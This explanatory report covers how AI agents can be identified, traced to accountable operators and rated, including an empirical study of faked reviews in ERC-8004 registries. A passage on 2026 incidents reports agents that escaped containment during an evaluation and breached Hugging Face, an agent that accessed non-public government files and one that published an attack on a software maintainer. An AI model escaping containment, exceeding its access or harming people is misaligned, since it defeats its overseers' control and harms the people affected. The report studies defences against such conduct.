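Keys let a marketplace tell an original agent from its clone, but they can't detect when a different agent is swapped in behind the same key. Behavioural tests can detect a swap, but a good imitation would pass as the trusted agent, and an honest update might fail. If "same agent" means "same configuration", an exact clone is the same agent and has an equally good claim to the record until its owner changes its instructions, for example by telling it to keep the money it handles.

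### Measurements of identity in language-model agents

Perrier and Bennett have tried to measure how stable an agent's identity is. They had called for such tests in *Position* (2025), which argues that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents. Their *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as the set of its attributes that stay nearly constant over a chosen period. Identity then depends on the attributes and the period considered. This suits the seller's case well, because the agent might keep the same name for years but the same delivery rate for only a week.

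They propose five scores. Identifiability measures whether repeated copies give matching descriptions of themselves:

I = the largest share of N answers that lie within distance δ of one expected description.

Continuity measures whether the agent recalls facts from earlier in a session, and consistency measures whether it gives matching answers when a question is reworded. Persistence measures how similar its account of itself and its aims is across sessions. Recovery measures how far it returns to its starting state after a misleading prompt and a correction.

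The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an invented profile such as "EcoUrban Architect". They then gave it prompts such as "Please state your name and primary function" and used software to compare its answers with the profile, typically over 30 to 50 trials per condition. Each experiment focused on one of five scores but reported them all.

| Experiment's focus | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
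|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall within a session | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate sessions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correction after a misleading prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The column of zeros is weaker evidence that agents lack a persistent identity than Hu and colleagues suggest when they treat it as direct confirmation. Perrier and Bennett themselves write that the zeros don't mean a total lack of identity, and that a less strict matching rule could give a different result. Every entry is exactly 0 or 1, which is odd for shares of dozens of trials and suggests that the thresholds strongly affect the results. The reworded questions were like "What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital city", and it's hard to believe that the model kept naming different cities. The model was also small,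 and much stronger ones have since replaced it.

A more basic problem is that the identifiability score measures what the agent says about itself. The seller's customers need the agent to keep delivering files. It doesn't have to know its own name, because the registry and the key identify it. In a side experiment, the agent had to plan after a simulated break between sessions, with and without a memory that retrieved notes from the earlier session. Persistence was perfect in both cases, but the agent planned better without the memory. So an agent can keep the same description of itself while the quality of its work changes.

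Hu and colleagues also report on experiments by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and others in *The Artificial Self* (2026), which varied what a model took itself to be: a single instance, the weights, a persona or the whole system around the model. Changing this self-conception altered behaviour as much as changing the model's goals did, and interviewers' expectations affected how models described themselves. Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no core self. Douglas and his colleagues are more hopeful and want developers to help AIs form coherent and cooperative self-images. At the least, the findings mean that a marketplace can't find the right unit by asking the agent.

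### Binding the identifier to the configuration

Instead of looking for a stable agent, engineers can try to make changes visible. Configuration binding ties the identifier cryptographically to the parts that produce the behaviour, so that a swap breaks the match. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, take the idea furthest and use the program itself as the identity. Applied to the seller, the scheme would work like this:

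1. The company computes a commitment to the agent's program, a short value that fits only that program. It registers this value on a blockchain as the agent's identifier.
2. When a customer connects, the company runs the program in a special environment, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This produces a proof that the committed program really generated the output.
3. The customer's software checks the proof against the registered value. It learns that the two match without seeing the code or the private settings.

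If the company replaced the program, the proof would fail. The scheme also checks the owner's biometric data before the agent will work, so a stranger can't operate it. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a proof takes only milliseconds to verify.

The protection covers only what was committed to. The seller's company rents its model, and the program that sends requests to it stays the same when the provider updates the model. To close this gap, the provider would have to supply proofs too. Timing also matters. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) raises the question of whether the agent then carries out the action that passed the check. A customer might verify the seller when paying, but the cleaning is due hours later and may not happen.

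Ramil and colleagues add a check on behaviour. Their framework combines a hash of the model with a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of performance measurements over time, and raises an alarm when the two no longer match. It is meant to detect an agent that earns a high reputation under a valid identifier and then secretly switches to a malicious model. Because the check is based on behaviour, it doesn't depend on an honest certificate issuer, and in principle it would also detect a change in a rented model.

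Fingerprinting, however, requires observing enough of an agent's conduct. If the new model skips one order in ten, there is still a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that the first twenty files all arrive. A company that knows which measurements count can also keep those steady and cheat elsewhere, which is why Hu and colleagues expect an arms race over fingerprints.

### When a change should reset the record

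A marketplace that can detect changes to an agent must also decide how to respond to them. Hu and colleagues propose that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory should trigger an automatic re-evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. They mention a "granularity problem" but leave it unsolved, and it is more serious than the name suggests.

Under the strict rule, any change to the agent's configuration starts a new record. The company takes 20 orders a week and changes something every week, which is normal for software, so its record never contains more than 20 orders. Even if all 20 files arrive, a customer who wants 95 percent confidence can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. After 400 deliveries without a failure, the customer could rule out a rate of one in a hundred, but the company never reaches 400 under this rule. If the agent's memory counts as part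 of the configuration, the record restarts after every job.

The lenient rule ignores changes, so the seller keeps its record when its model is replaced. Before the swap, 9 of the seller's 412 orders had failed, a delivery rate of 97.8 percent. If the new model fails one order in four, the record after 20 more orders would be 14 failures in 432, and customers would see a delivery rate of 96.8 percent. They would expect a failure risk of about 3 percent when the actual risk is 25 percent.

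The size of a change to an agent's files is a bad guide to how much its conduct changes, which is a problem for the compromise of resetting an agent's reputation only after big changes. Adding the four words "maximise the account balance" to the instructions could change the agent's conduct a lot, while moving the whole agent to a faster server may change nothing that a customer would notice.

The strict rule would also let a company with a terrible rating get a clean record by adding a comma to its agent's instructions, without having to register under a new name. A marketplace could prevent this by letting good ratings expire after a change while keeping complaints. However, a company that had fixed the fault would still be penalized for it, so companies would have less reason to fix faults.

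Keeping two records would avoid the worst of this. One would cover the account's whole history and the other only its present configuration, such as "432 orders, 14 complaints; since the last change, 20 orders, 5 complaints". This would expose the swap within weeks while keeping the company's earlier record visible. The marketplace could also require a new audit after a change of model, though 100 test orders would equal five weeks of business for this seller.

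Aviation separates an aircraft's identity from its approval, so a modified aircraft keeps its tail number but must be recertified. Hu and colleagues reject the comparison between tail numbers and agent identifiers, because an airframe is physically stable and modifying it requires recertification and leaves material traces, whereas an agent's configuration can change silently. They are right about current agents, but configuration binding is an attempt to supply the missing trace. With that trace, a modified agent could also keep its identifier and have to be recertified. This would require an inspector and an agreed list of the modifications that matter, which agents still lack. Until someone provides them, the company that deploys an agent decides for itself whether to disclose a change of model.

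## Tracing an agent to an accountable principal

If the company can swap the seller's model without telling anyone, the customer may never learn which model lost her file, but she can still get her 200 dollars back if she can find the company. To find it, someone has to establish which agent took the order, who was operating that agent, and which person or firm is legally responsible for the operator. Each step can fail separately. If each succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, customers would find the responsible person or firm only 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

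### Where the links break

Letting an agent use a person's login is enough to break the link between the agent and its actions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, points out that agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing are especially hard to tell apart from their users, because they bypass the interfaces where a service would check a program's permissions. Suppose an employee of the seller's company lets the agent use her marketplace account. When the customer complains, the log lists the employee as having accepted the order. The company can blame her and she can blame the agent, because the log is consistent with both accounts.

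A signature can prove that the agent accepted an order, but not that it failed to deliver the file. The marketplace needs an agreed deadline and a receipt for every delivery, so that a missing receipt counts as evidence of non-delivery.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, does not always link an agent to its operator. MCP let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. This saves work when many agents use many services, but South criticises it for creating large numbers of anonymous clients with no connection to a developer or organisation. A seller agent registered this way would have a valid ID that did not identify its operator. One proposed fix is for operators to publish a description of the program at a web address they control, which would at least give investigators a domain name.

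A domain name or a cloud account leads to whoever opened it, perhaps under a false name or through a shell company with no assets. Large AI firms can also lack basic facts about their customers. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

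Even an identifiable company may deny that it is liable. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Other defences may succeed. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises, so an operator might escape liability by controlling its agent less. The customer with the missing file is in a better position than most victims because she paid for a delivery and can probably claim for breach of contract, whether or not anybody foresaw the failure.

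### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to check these links when the transaction takes place. They build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. OpenID Connect adds to OAuth's permissions a signed statement from an identity provider about who the user is. The proposal brings the agent into this arrangement. For the seller, it would work like this:

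1. An employee who may act for the company logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token for her, just as in an ordinary login.
2. She registers the seller agent with the provider. The agent receives an agent-ID token, which can carry the attributes that Chan and colleagues propose for agent IDs.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
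4. The agent presents the tokens to a marketplace. The marketplace checks the signatures, checks that the delegation token refers to this employee and this agent, and compares the requested action with the permission.

The marketplace now knows that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what it may do. If the agent then takes 200 dollars, the company can't easily claim that the agent was trading without permission. Courts already apply the doctrine of apparent authority to such disputes, which holds a principal to whatever a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent was allowed to do. South and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

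The main improvement over a borrowed login is that the records name both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the usual technique. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the user's token, and the server issues a new token that lists the user and the agent separately. The marketplace's log can then show that listclean-seller accepted the order on the employee's authority.

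Stating the permission precisely is harder. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce alone. They suggest that a user write something like "use the project folders but not the financial ones", that a language model translate this into formal access rules, and that the user check the result. Such rules work best for files, accounts and tools, which ordinary software can list and block. A rule can stop the agent from withdrawing money, but it is poorly suited to the seller's fault, because permission to take orders doesn't oblige the agent to fill them. The delegation token is therefore less useful for preventing the customer's loss than for helping her afterwards.

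A signed permission is also weak evidence of supervision. South gives the example of an agent managing an advertising budget, for which one instruction can set off hundreds of requests within seconds. People who have to approve every request soon approve them without reading. This may not matter much for liability, since contracts generally bind people who haven't read them. But the employee's signature on the seller's permissions doesn't prove that she has looked at how the agent trades.

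### When the agent passes work on

Suppose the seller hires another firm's agent to remove duplicates, and that agent hires a third to look up postcodes. The postal database that receives the request needs to verify the whole chain back to the seller's company, and permissions should shrink with each hire. The seller might be allowed to spend $500, the duplicate remover $50 of that and the lookup agent $5, and no agent could pass on more than it received.

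South describes two ways for an agent to pass on narrower permissions when it delegates. It can ask a central server for a narrower token each time, which takes longer but keeps control in one place. Or it can narrow its existing token without contacting anyone, using formats called Macaroons and Biscuits. The second method suits fast networks of agents from many firms, but it makes a permission hard to withdraw once it has been passed down the chain of agents.

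Agents can also misunderstand each other's limits. In an example from South and colleagues, an agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and states her limits in ordinary English. Bob answers with a formal version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and Alice or her user approves it. This leaves a record of what both sides understood. Bob's organisation still has to enforce the limit, which South and colleagues acknowledge could be a point of failure.

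As of April 2026, no widely deployed token format carried a complete delegation chain that a service could verify, according to *AI Identity*. An agent may also act for more than one principal. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme that treats delegations as a graph, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority remains. If two companies share the duplicate remover and it leaks a customer's address list, its name alone won't show which company is responsible, so the log has to record whose job it was doing at the time.

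### Know Your Agent

Banks must establish a customer's identity before opening an account, a duty known as "know your customer". "Know Your Agent" extends these checks to software. South describes one version, the KYAPay protocol, for an agent using a service where its principal has no account. The agent carries a signed token that combines verified identity claims with payment details, so it can sign up and pay in one step.

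KYAPay is made for agents that buy, but the seller agent collects money. The payment provider handling the customer's 200 dollars has probably already checked the company, as providers generally do with merchants. A Know Your Agent check would add a link between that merchant and this particular agent. Its value depends on how thorough the original check was, and a shell company with proper papers might pass that check.

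Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose stricter checks on agents when the stakes are higher. Their proposal came out of an August workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI labs, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Just as people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, agents would face stricter checks before opening accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. A registry would hold a profile of each agent, listing its components, its principal, what it may do and who approved that. Trading partners could ignore the profile, confirm only that the agent is registered, or ask for particular entries. A customer might reasonably skip the check for a two-dollar job, but should at least find out whether the registry lists a principal before prepaying 200 dollars.

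### A different label for each service

Hadfield and colleagues want agents to be traceable without every service learning who is behind them. They rely on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which OpenID Connect already supports for people. Each service sees its own label for the same account holder. An identity provider can compute the labels like this:

label = hash(service name, account number, secret)

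Only the provider knows the secret used to generate the labels. A service always gets the same label for a given agent, so it can recognise the agent when it returns. Other services get different labels for that agent, so two services that compare their lists find no match.

One marketplace might know the seller agent as "7f3a" and another as "c91e", and neither would learn the company's name. Hadfield and colleagues compare such a label to a license plate, which means little to passers-by but lets an authority look up the owner. A registry run by a neutral third party could hold the principal's details and release them through due process of law if the agent caused harm. The customer would take label 7f3a and her proof of payment to a court, which would get the company's name from the registry.

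They say this could start with industry adoption, without new legislation. That may be true of the technology, but a voluntary registry can identify only those who sign up. A company that planned to keep the money would stay out unless marketplaces or payment providers required registration.

Pairwise labels also hide an agent's record on one marketplace from buyers on another. If 9 customers complain about 7f3a, buyers on the other marketplace see no complaints about c91e. The registry could report the total complaints under all of an agent's labels, but if the figures are exact, two marketplaces that both receive "9 complaints in 412 orders" can guess that they are dealing with the same agent. Rounded figures would make this harder.

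The conflict is less serious if buyers and sellers follow different rules. A company that takes prepayment from the public has a weak claim to anonymity, so its agent could carry one public name everywhere. Someone whose agent buys medicine or looks for a new job has a much stronger claim, so pairwise labels make more sense for buyers' agents.

### What traceability costs users

Flanagan, who works on identity standards, accepts that liability is perhaps the best reason to identify agents that do anything important. But Flanagan asks which problem identification is supposed to solve, because different problems require different information and some don't require an identity at all. Services may also have commercial reasons to identify agents. An agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models, and a shop that asks for an agent's identity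 on safety grounds could use it to keep such agents out.

She is still more concerned that services will link the requests a person makes through agents. She notes how much effort has gone into limiting tracking across websites, and a common agent identifier could bring that tracking back.

South and colleagues concede that in their design, pairwise labels protect the user from the services but not from the identity provider. A provider such as Google or Facebook mediates every sign-in, so it could follow an agent across services and build a profile of its user. Signed credentials that an agent presents directly would reduce the problem, and with selective disclosure the agent could prove that it may spend 500 dollars without identifying anyone. But credentials would need new tools for renewing and withdrawing permissions, while OpenID Connect already has well-tested ones. South and colleagues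 expect a mixture of OpenID Connect and credentials to be most practical.

The case for traceability seems strong for prepaid sales. Some payment firm has to know where the money goes, so having it keep the seller's name and release it after a legal claim adds little surveillance. The case against traceability is stronger for an agent that only reads public web pages, since it can do much less harm and a record of its visits would show what its user reads. A single registry covering both would attract thieves. It would also depend on the courts and laws of its host country, and some governments would like to know whose agent has criticised them.

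### Attribution in three incidents from 2026

Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disclosed a breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

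If the agents' traffic had carried a signed label naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company as soon as it noticed the intrusion, perhaps a week earlier. But an agent that is breaking into a server has no reason to identify itself. The label would have to come from network equipment that marks everything the agents send, and these agents had already escaped their containment. Labels for individual agents would also have helped to separate the 700 from the rest, but the company's name was enough for legal action. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one, claiming that the company had developed and tested capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit puts pressure on OpenAI, but the court has not yet ruled on the claim.

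In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on the government's Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed it publicly. A later government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. An identifier in the portal's logs could have alerted the government in June, if the agent had presented one and somebody had read the logs. It would not have shortened the delay after August, because by then OpenAI knew the agent was its own. A duty to report such incidents within days would have helped more.

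In the third case, an agent published an attack in February on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The target of such an attack can see which account posted it but can't tell from the account name who runs the agent. A registered identifier would give the target somebody to ask for a correction and, failing that, to sue, though it would not undo the publication. A registry would have to decide whether a hostile article is harmful enough to justify naming the operator. If it named operators too readily, people could use complaints to unmask critics who had done nothing wrong.

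### Official schemes

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on agents inside organisations, such as assistants that manage calendars or help to write software. The project would link agents to particular users and log what the agents do. The initial effort would not cover external agents from untrusted sources, which include the seller agent from a customer's point of view.

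NIST has since widened the scope with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, which sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover both business and consumer uses. Under these principles, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles.

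The project was still collecting comments in mid-November. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offered a summary of earlier responses and listed a draft project description as forthcoming. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The project plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, so nobody will have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

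Fifty-four governments backed a group on trust and identity for humans and agents at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The group began work in July. Biometric Update reports that the union's security standards group expanded its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 within a year. Standards can specify what evidence an agent must leave behind, but governments still have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

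The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register themselves and the system in an EU database before they put it on the market. The rule is narrow, and an agent that cleans address lists would probably not count as high-risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that the database records that a system exists and who provides it, but doesn't connect the entry to what the system does when it runs.

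### The registry in *Law at the Speed of AI*

The paper's own proposal is much broader. Every agent that does anything of consequence would need an entry in a legal registry, tied to an identified person or company, before others would deal with it. The paper compares this to the registration of companies, cars and ships, which doesn't prevent accidents but ensures that somebody is there to answer for them. In the seller's case:

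1. The company registers the agent when it creates it. A founding document records who created the agent and on what authority.
2. Machine-readable contracts set out what the agent may do. A trading partner can sign one too, for example to settle in advance who bears which losses.
3. Before each significant act, software on both sides checks the agent's credential against these contracts. It lets the act go ahead, refuses it or refers it to a human.
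4. Each sub-agent gets its own entry under the seller's, with permissions no wider than the seller's own.
5. The parties keep a record of every check, which outsiders can't see.

The public part of the registry omits names. A government could run the registry or accredit an independent operator, which would owe duties to a court or regulator and have no ties to AI companies.

Under this design, a company cannot easily claim that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, because it has signed a statement of what it allowed the agent to do. A footnote in *Law at the Speed of AI* limits this point to disputes between the company and parties it has dealt with. In disputes with outsiders, a court would still ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen.

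But taking a prepaid order is within the seller agent's authority, so such an order would always pass the checks. The registry would help the customer find the company afterwards, but it could prevent the loss only if a contract contained a rule such as "no new orders while an old one is overdue". The registry also might not have covered the two OpenAI incidents, because they happened during testing and the paper applies registration to deployed agents, although it also says registration works best from the moment of creation.

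The paper acknowledges that the reduction in harm depends on the share of agents that register. It recommends that organisations turn away unregistered agents, including their own unregistered sub-agents. An agent with no principal would then find few partners, but a dishonest operator could still trade wherever people don't check registration. The paper also mentions legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal to reward registration with legal protections, which might attract honest companies more than fraudulent ones. The protocols come from Nooriam, a company that would benefit from their adoption. The paper lists a threat model and empirical validation among its open questions.

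### What happened when telephone calls became traceable

The United States has tried something similar with telephone calls. Fraudsters used to make any number appear on the recipient's screen. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call starts signs it and states how much it knows about the call's origin. At the highest level, the carrier vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer may use the number. At the lowest, it knows only where the call entered its network. Large carriers had to adopt the system by the end of June 2021.

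YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated that Americans received a little over 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and just under 53 billion in 2024. These totals are an imperfect test of traceability because they include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, older parts of the telephone network lose the signatures, and there might have been even more calls without the system. Still, a large fall would probably have shown up in the totals.

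A likely reason is that the carrier's signature vouches only for the caller's right to use the number, not for what the caller says. A fraudster who rents a number legitimately can therefore get a call signed at the highest level. The signature makes it easier to find the carrier that let the call in, but someone still has to investigate, and the carrier or caller has to lose something as a result.

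The seller's customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if each customer could trace the missing file to the company with certainty, each claim is for 200 dollars, and a lawyer would cost more than that. A company that fails a few customers a month has little to fear if they don't pursue their claims, unless somebody adds up their complaints.

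## Interaction records and reputation scores

People often use "reputation" to refer to logs, ratings and scores alike. A log records what happened. For example, it might show that a customer paid a seller agent 200 dollars and uploaded her addresses at 14:02 on 3 May, and that the agent had not sent back a file by the deadline the next day. A rating is what somebody says happened, such as "one star, it never arrived". A score summarises many ratings in one number.

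Errors can enter the log, the ratings and the score. The company usually keeps the log itself and can delete a line. A customer may give one star because she overlooked the email with her file, and a rival may do so out of malice. Even if the ratings are honest and the marketplace calculates the score correctly, its formula can hide the theft.

### Fifty good jobs and one theft

Suppose the seller delivers 50 files and every customer rates it 100. It then keeps the 51st customer's money, and she rates it 0. A plain average gives all 51 ratings the same weight:

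5,000 / 51 = 98.0

A recency-weighted average gives more weight to recent ratings. If each rating counts 90 percent as much as the one after it, the theft has a weight of 1 and the 50 good jobs have a combined weight of about 9, so the score drops to 90.

A marketplace can also weight each rating by the rater's standing. Suppose 10 of the satisfied customers have established accounts with a weight of 1, and the other 40 have new accounts with a weight of 0.1. Their praise has a total weight of 14. The score is 14/15, or 93.3 out of 100, if the victim is an established customer, but 14/14.1, or 99.3, if she is new.

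| Scoring rule | Right after the theft | After 20 more good jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Recency-weighted | 90.0 | 98.8 |
| Weighted by rater, established victim | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Weighted by rater, new victim | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The plain average barely changes. The recency-weighted score drops enough to alert the next few customers, but this seller fills 20 orders in a week, and after that week the score is higher than the plain average. Weighting by rater reduces the effect of fake praise from new accounts, but it also discounts complaints from real first-time customers, so a seller that knew the weights would steal from newcomers.

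Weighting ratings by who gave them requires a score for each rater, which depends on the scores of whoever rated them. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, resolves this circularity by starting from a few participants whom the operator trusts in advance and repeating the calculation until the scores settle. Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) that such methods assume fairly stable identities and don't directly deal with an operator who replaces an agent's code.

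None of these rules takes the price of a job into account. If the seller cleans 50 small files for 2 dollars each and then keeps one payment of 200 dollars, its plain average is still 98. Weighting each rating by the size of the order would lower it to 33.

### How many customers must know the record

Nowak and Sigmund's condition for cooperation through reputation, q > c / b, sets a minimum for any record system. The probability of knowing someone's record (q) must exceed the cost of helping (c) divided by the benefit to the recipient (b). If helping costs 1 and the help is worth 5, q must exceed 0.2.

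The reasoning is short. Imagine a community whose members help everyone except those they know to be cheats. In each round a member in good standing receives help worth b and gives help that costs c. A cheat gives nothing, and receives help only from those who don't know the cheat's record, which is worth b(1 − q) on average. Cheating is the worse choice if

b(1 − q) < b − c,

which simplifies to q > c / b. With the numbers above, an honest member gains 4 per round. A cheat gains 4.5 if 10 percent of the others know the record, and 3.5 if 30 percent do.

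A record system can have an entry for every sale and still fail this test, because q is the chance that a particular customer knows the seller's true record when she decides whether to pay. Suppose 60 percent of victims report a theft, 70 percent of those reports stay attached to the right agent, and half of all customers look at the record. Then q is about 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, just enough to deter cheating. If only 40 percent of customers look, q falls to 0.17 and cheating becomes profitable. Both values are far below the threshold of one half for the data-cleaning job.

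Fabricated praise also lowers q, because a customer who reads 50 invented reviews has looked at the record but still doesn't know what the seller has done. The condition also assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat responds to the consequences. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents do.

### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, is an attempt to keep such records in public, on a ledger that no single company can edit. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It has registries for identity, reputation and validation. In the seller's case they would work like this:

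1. The company registers the agent in the identity registry. The registry issues a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses.
2. A customer finds the agent, reads the file and places an order. She pays outside the registries, for example through x402, a protocol for paying over the web.
3. After the job, she enters feedback in the reputation registry. This consists of a number, up to two tags that indicate what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. She can revoke the feedback later, but it stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, so the company could show that it gave her a refund.
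4. The next customer's software asks the registry for an average. It has to choose whose feedback to include, and it can restrict the average to one tag.
5. For more valuable work, the company can use the validation registry to ask a named validator for a check. The validator might redo the job, or verify a cryptographic proof that a certain model did it, and then enters a result.

The last step isn't generally available. According to Singh, the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework, so the official deployment includes only the label and the ratings.

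An earlier version of the specification on Ethereum's standards site limited scores to between 0 and 100 and expected the agent to sign a permission before a customer could rate it. A seller that planned to steal could have withheld the signature. The contracts now in use let any account rate any agent, except that owners and operators can't rate their own. A cheated customer can therefore complain without the seller's consent, but people who have never bought anything can also leave feedback.

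An owner can also sell the identity token. Singh warns that the buyer gets the agent's record with it, so the 50 good jobs may be the work of a previous owner.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every identity and reputation entry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the launch of the registries (29 January 2026 on Ethereum, about 3 February on the other two) to 13 May. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

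| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of entering one piece of feedback | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
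| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents weren't offering services. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no registration file. Even the agents that list a service may not provide it.

Almost none of the feedback included evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. An honest customer may not bother to attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and only 6.2 percent had. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but that seems unlikely to account for nearly all of them.

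On Base, only 770 pieces of feedback declared a payment proof, and 92.6 percent of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for feedback without any evidence. The registry doesn't check the proofs, but 669 of them referred to a real payment. These payments need not have come from independent customers, because the seller's company could order a file from itself, pay itself 200 dollars and lose only the fees.

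Even when reviewers are honest, the numbers they enter in the registry are hard to combine, because they use the same field for different things. Some enter ratings from 0 to 100, while others enter ratings from 0 to 5, yes-or-no answers or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, ratings with the tag "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, so reviewers evidently use two scales under one tag. If one satisfied customer gives the seller 5 out of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100, its average is 52.5.

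An agent's score on one blockchain also doesn't predict its score on another. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two scores.

### What a false reputation costs

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts numbers up to 10^38 in either direction. One reviewer can therefore move any agent's average to any target. For an agent with n ratings and an average of m, the rating that moves the average to a target t is

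v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The seller with 50 good jobs and one theft has 51 ratings that add up to 5,000. One more rating of 174 would raise its average from 98.0 to 99.5, and one of −5,000 from a rival would lower it to zero. In a real example from Xiong and colleagues, the agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, which one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered to zero.

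Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but fake ratings would still be cheap. With the cap, the median agent on each blockchain would need only one extra perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Xiong and colleagues therefore put the median cost of manipulation at the cost of one entry, from 0.27 cents on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum. This cost is low partly because most agents have few ratings. Manipulating a busier agent's score would cost more, though not much more. A seller that steals from a quarter of its customers and has 20 honest ratings would average 75 and need 30 perfect fakes to reach 90. Those would cost about 8 cents on Base and 1.65 dollars on Ethereum, not counting the cost of setting up new accounts.

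Xiong and colleagues also compare these costs with the money at stake. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received 70 cents in total, 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The comparison is rough because an attacker can't steal an agent's past income. The low median also suggests that most of these agents had very little business to protect, so the findings may not show how hard people would try to cheat in a busier market.

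### Who wrote the feedback

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identifiers to pass for many independent parties. An owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by rating it from a new account. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced who first put money into each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source.

A shared source of money is evidence, but not proof, that one person controls the accounts. Two strangers who bought cryptocurrency at the same exchange might have the same first funder. The study excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary account, so the percentages of flagged reviewers may be too high.

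The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence, because independent customers don't act as these accounts did. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then did nothing more. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback about only 312 agents, and 73 percent of their scores were exactly 70.

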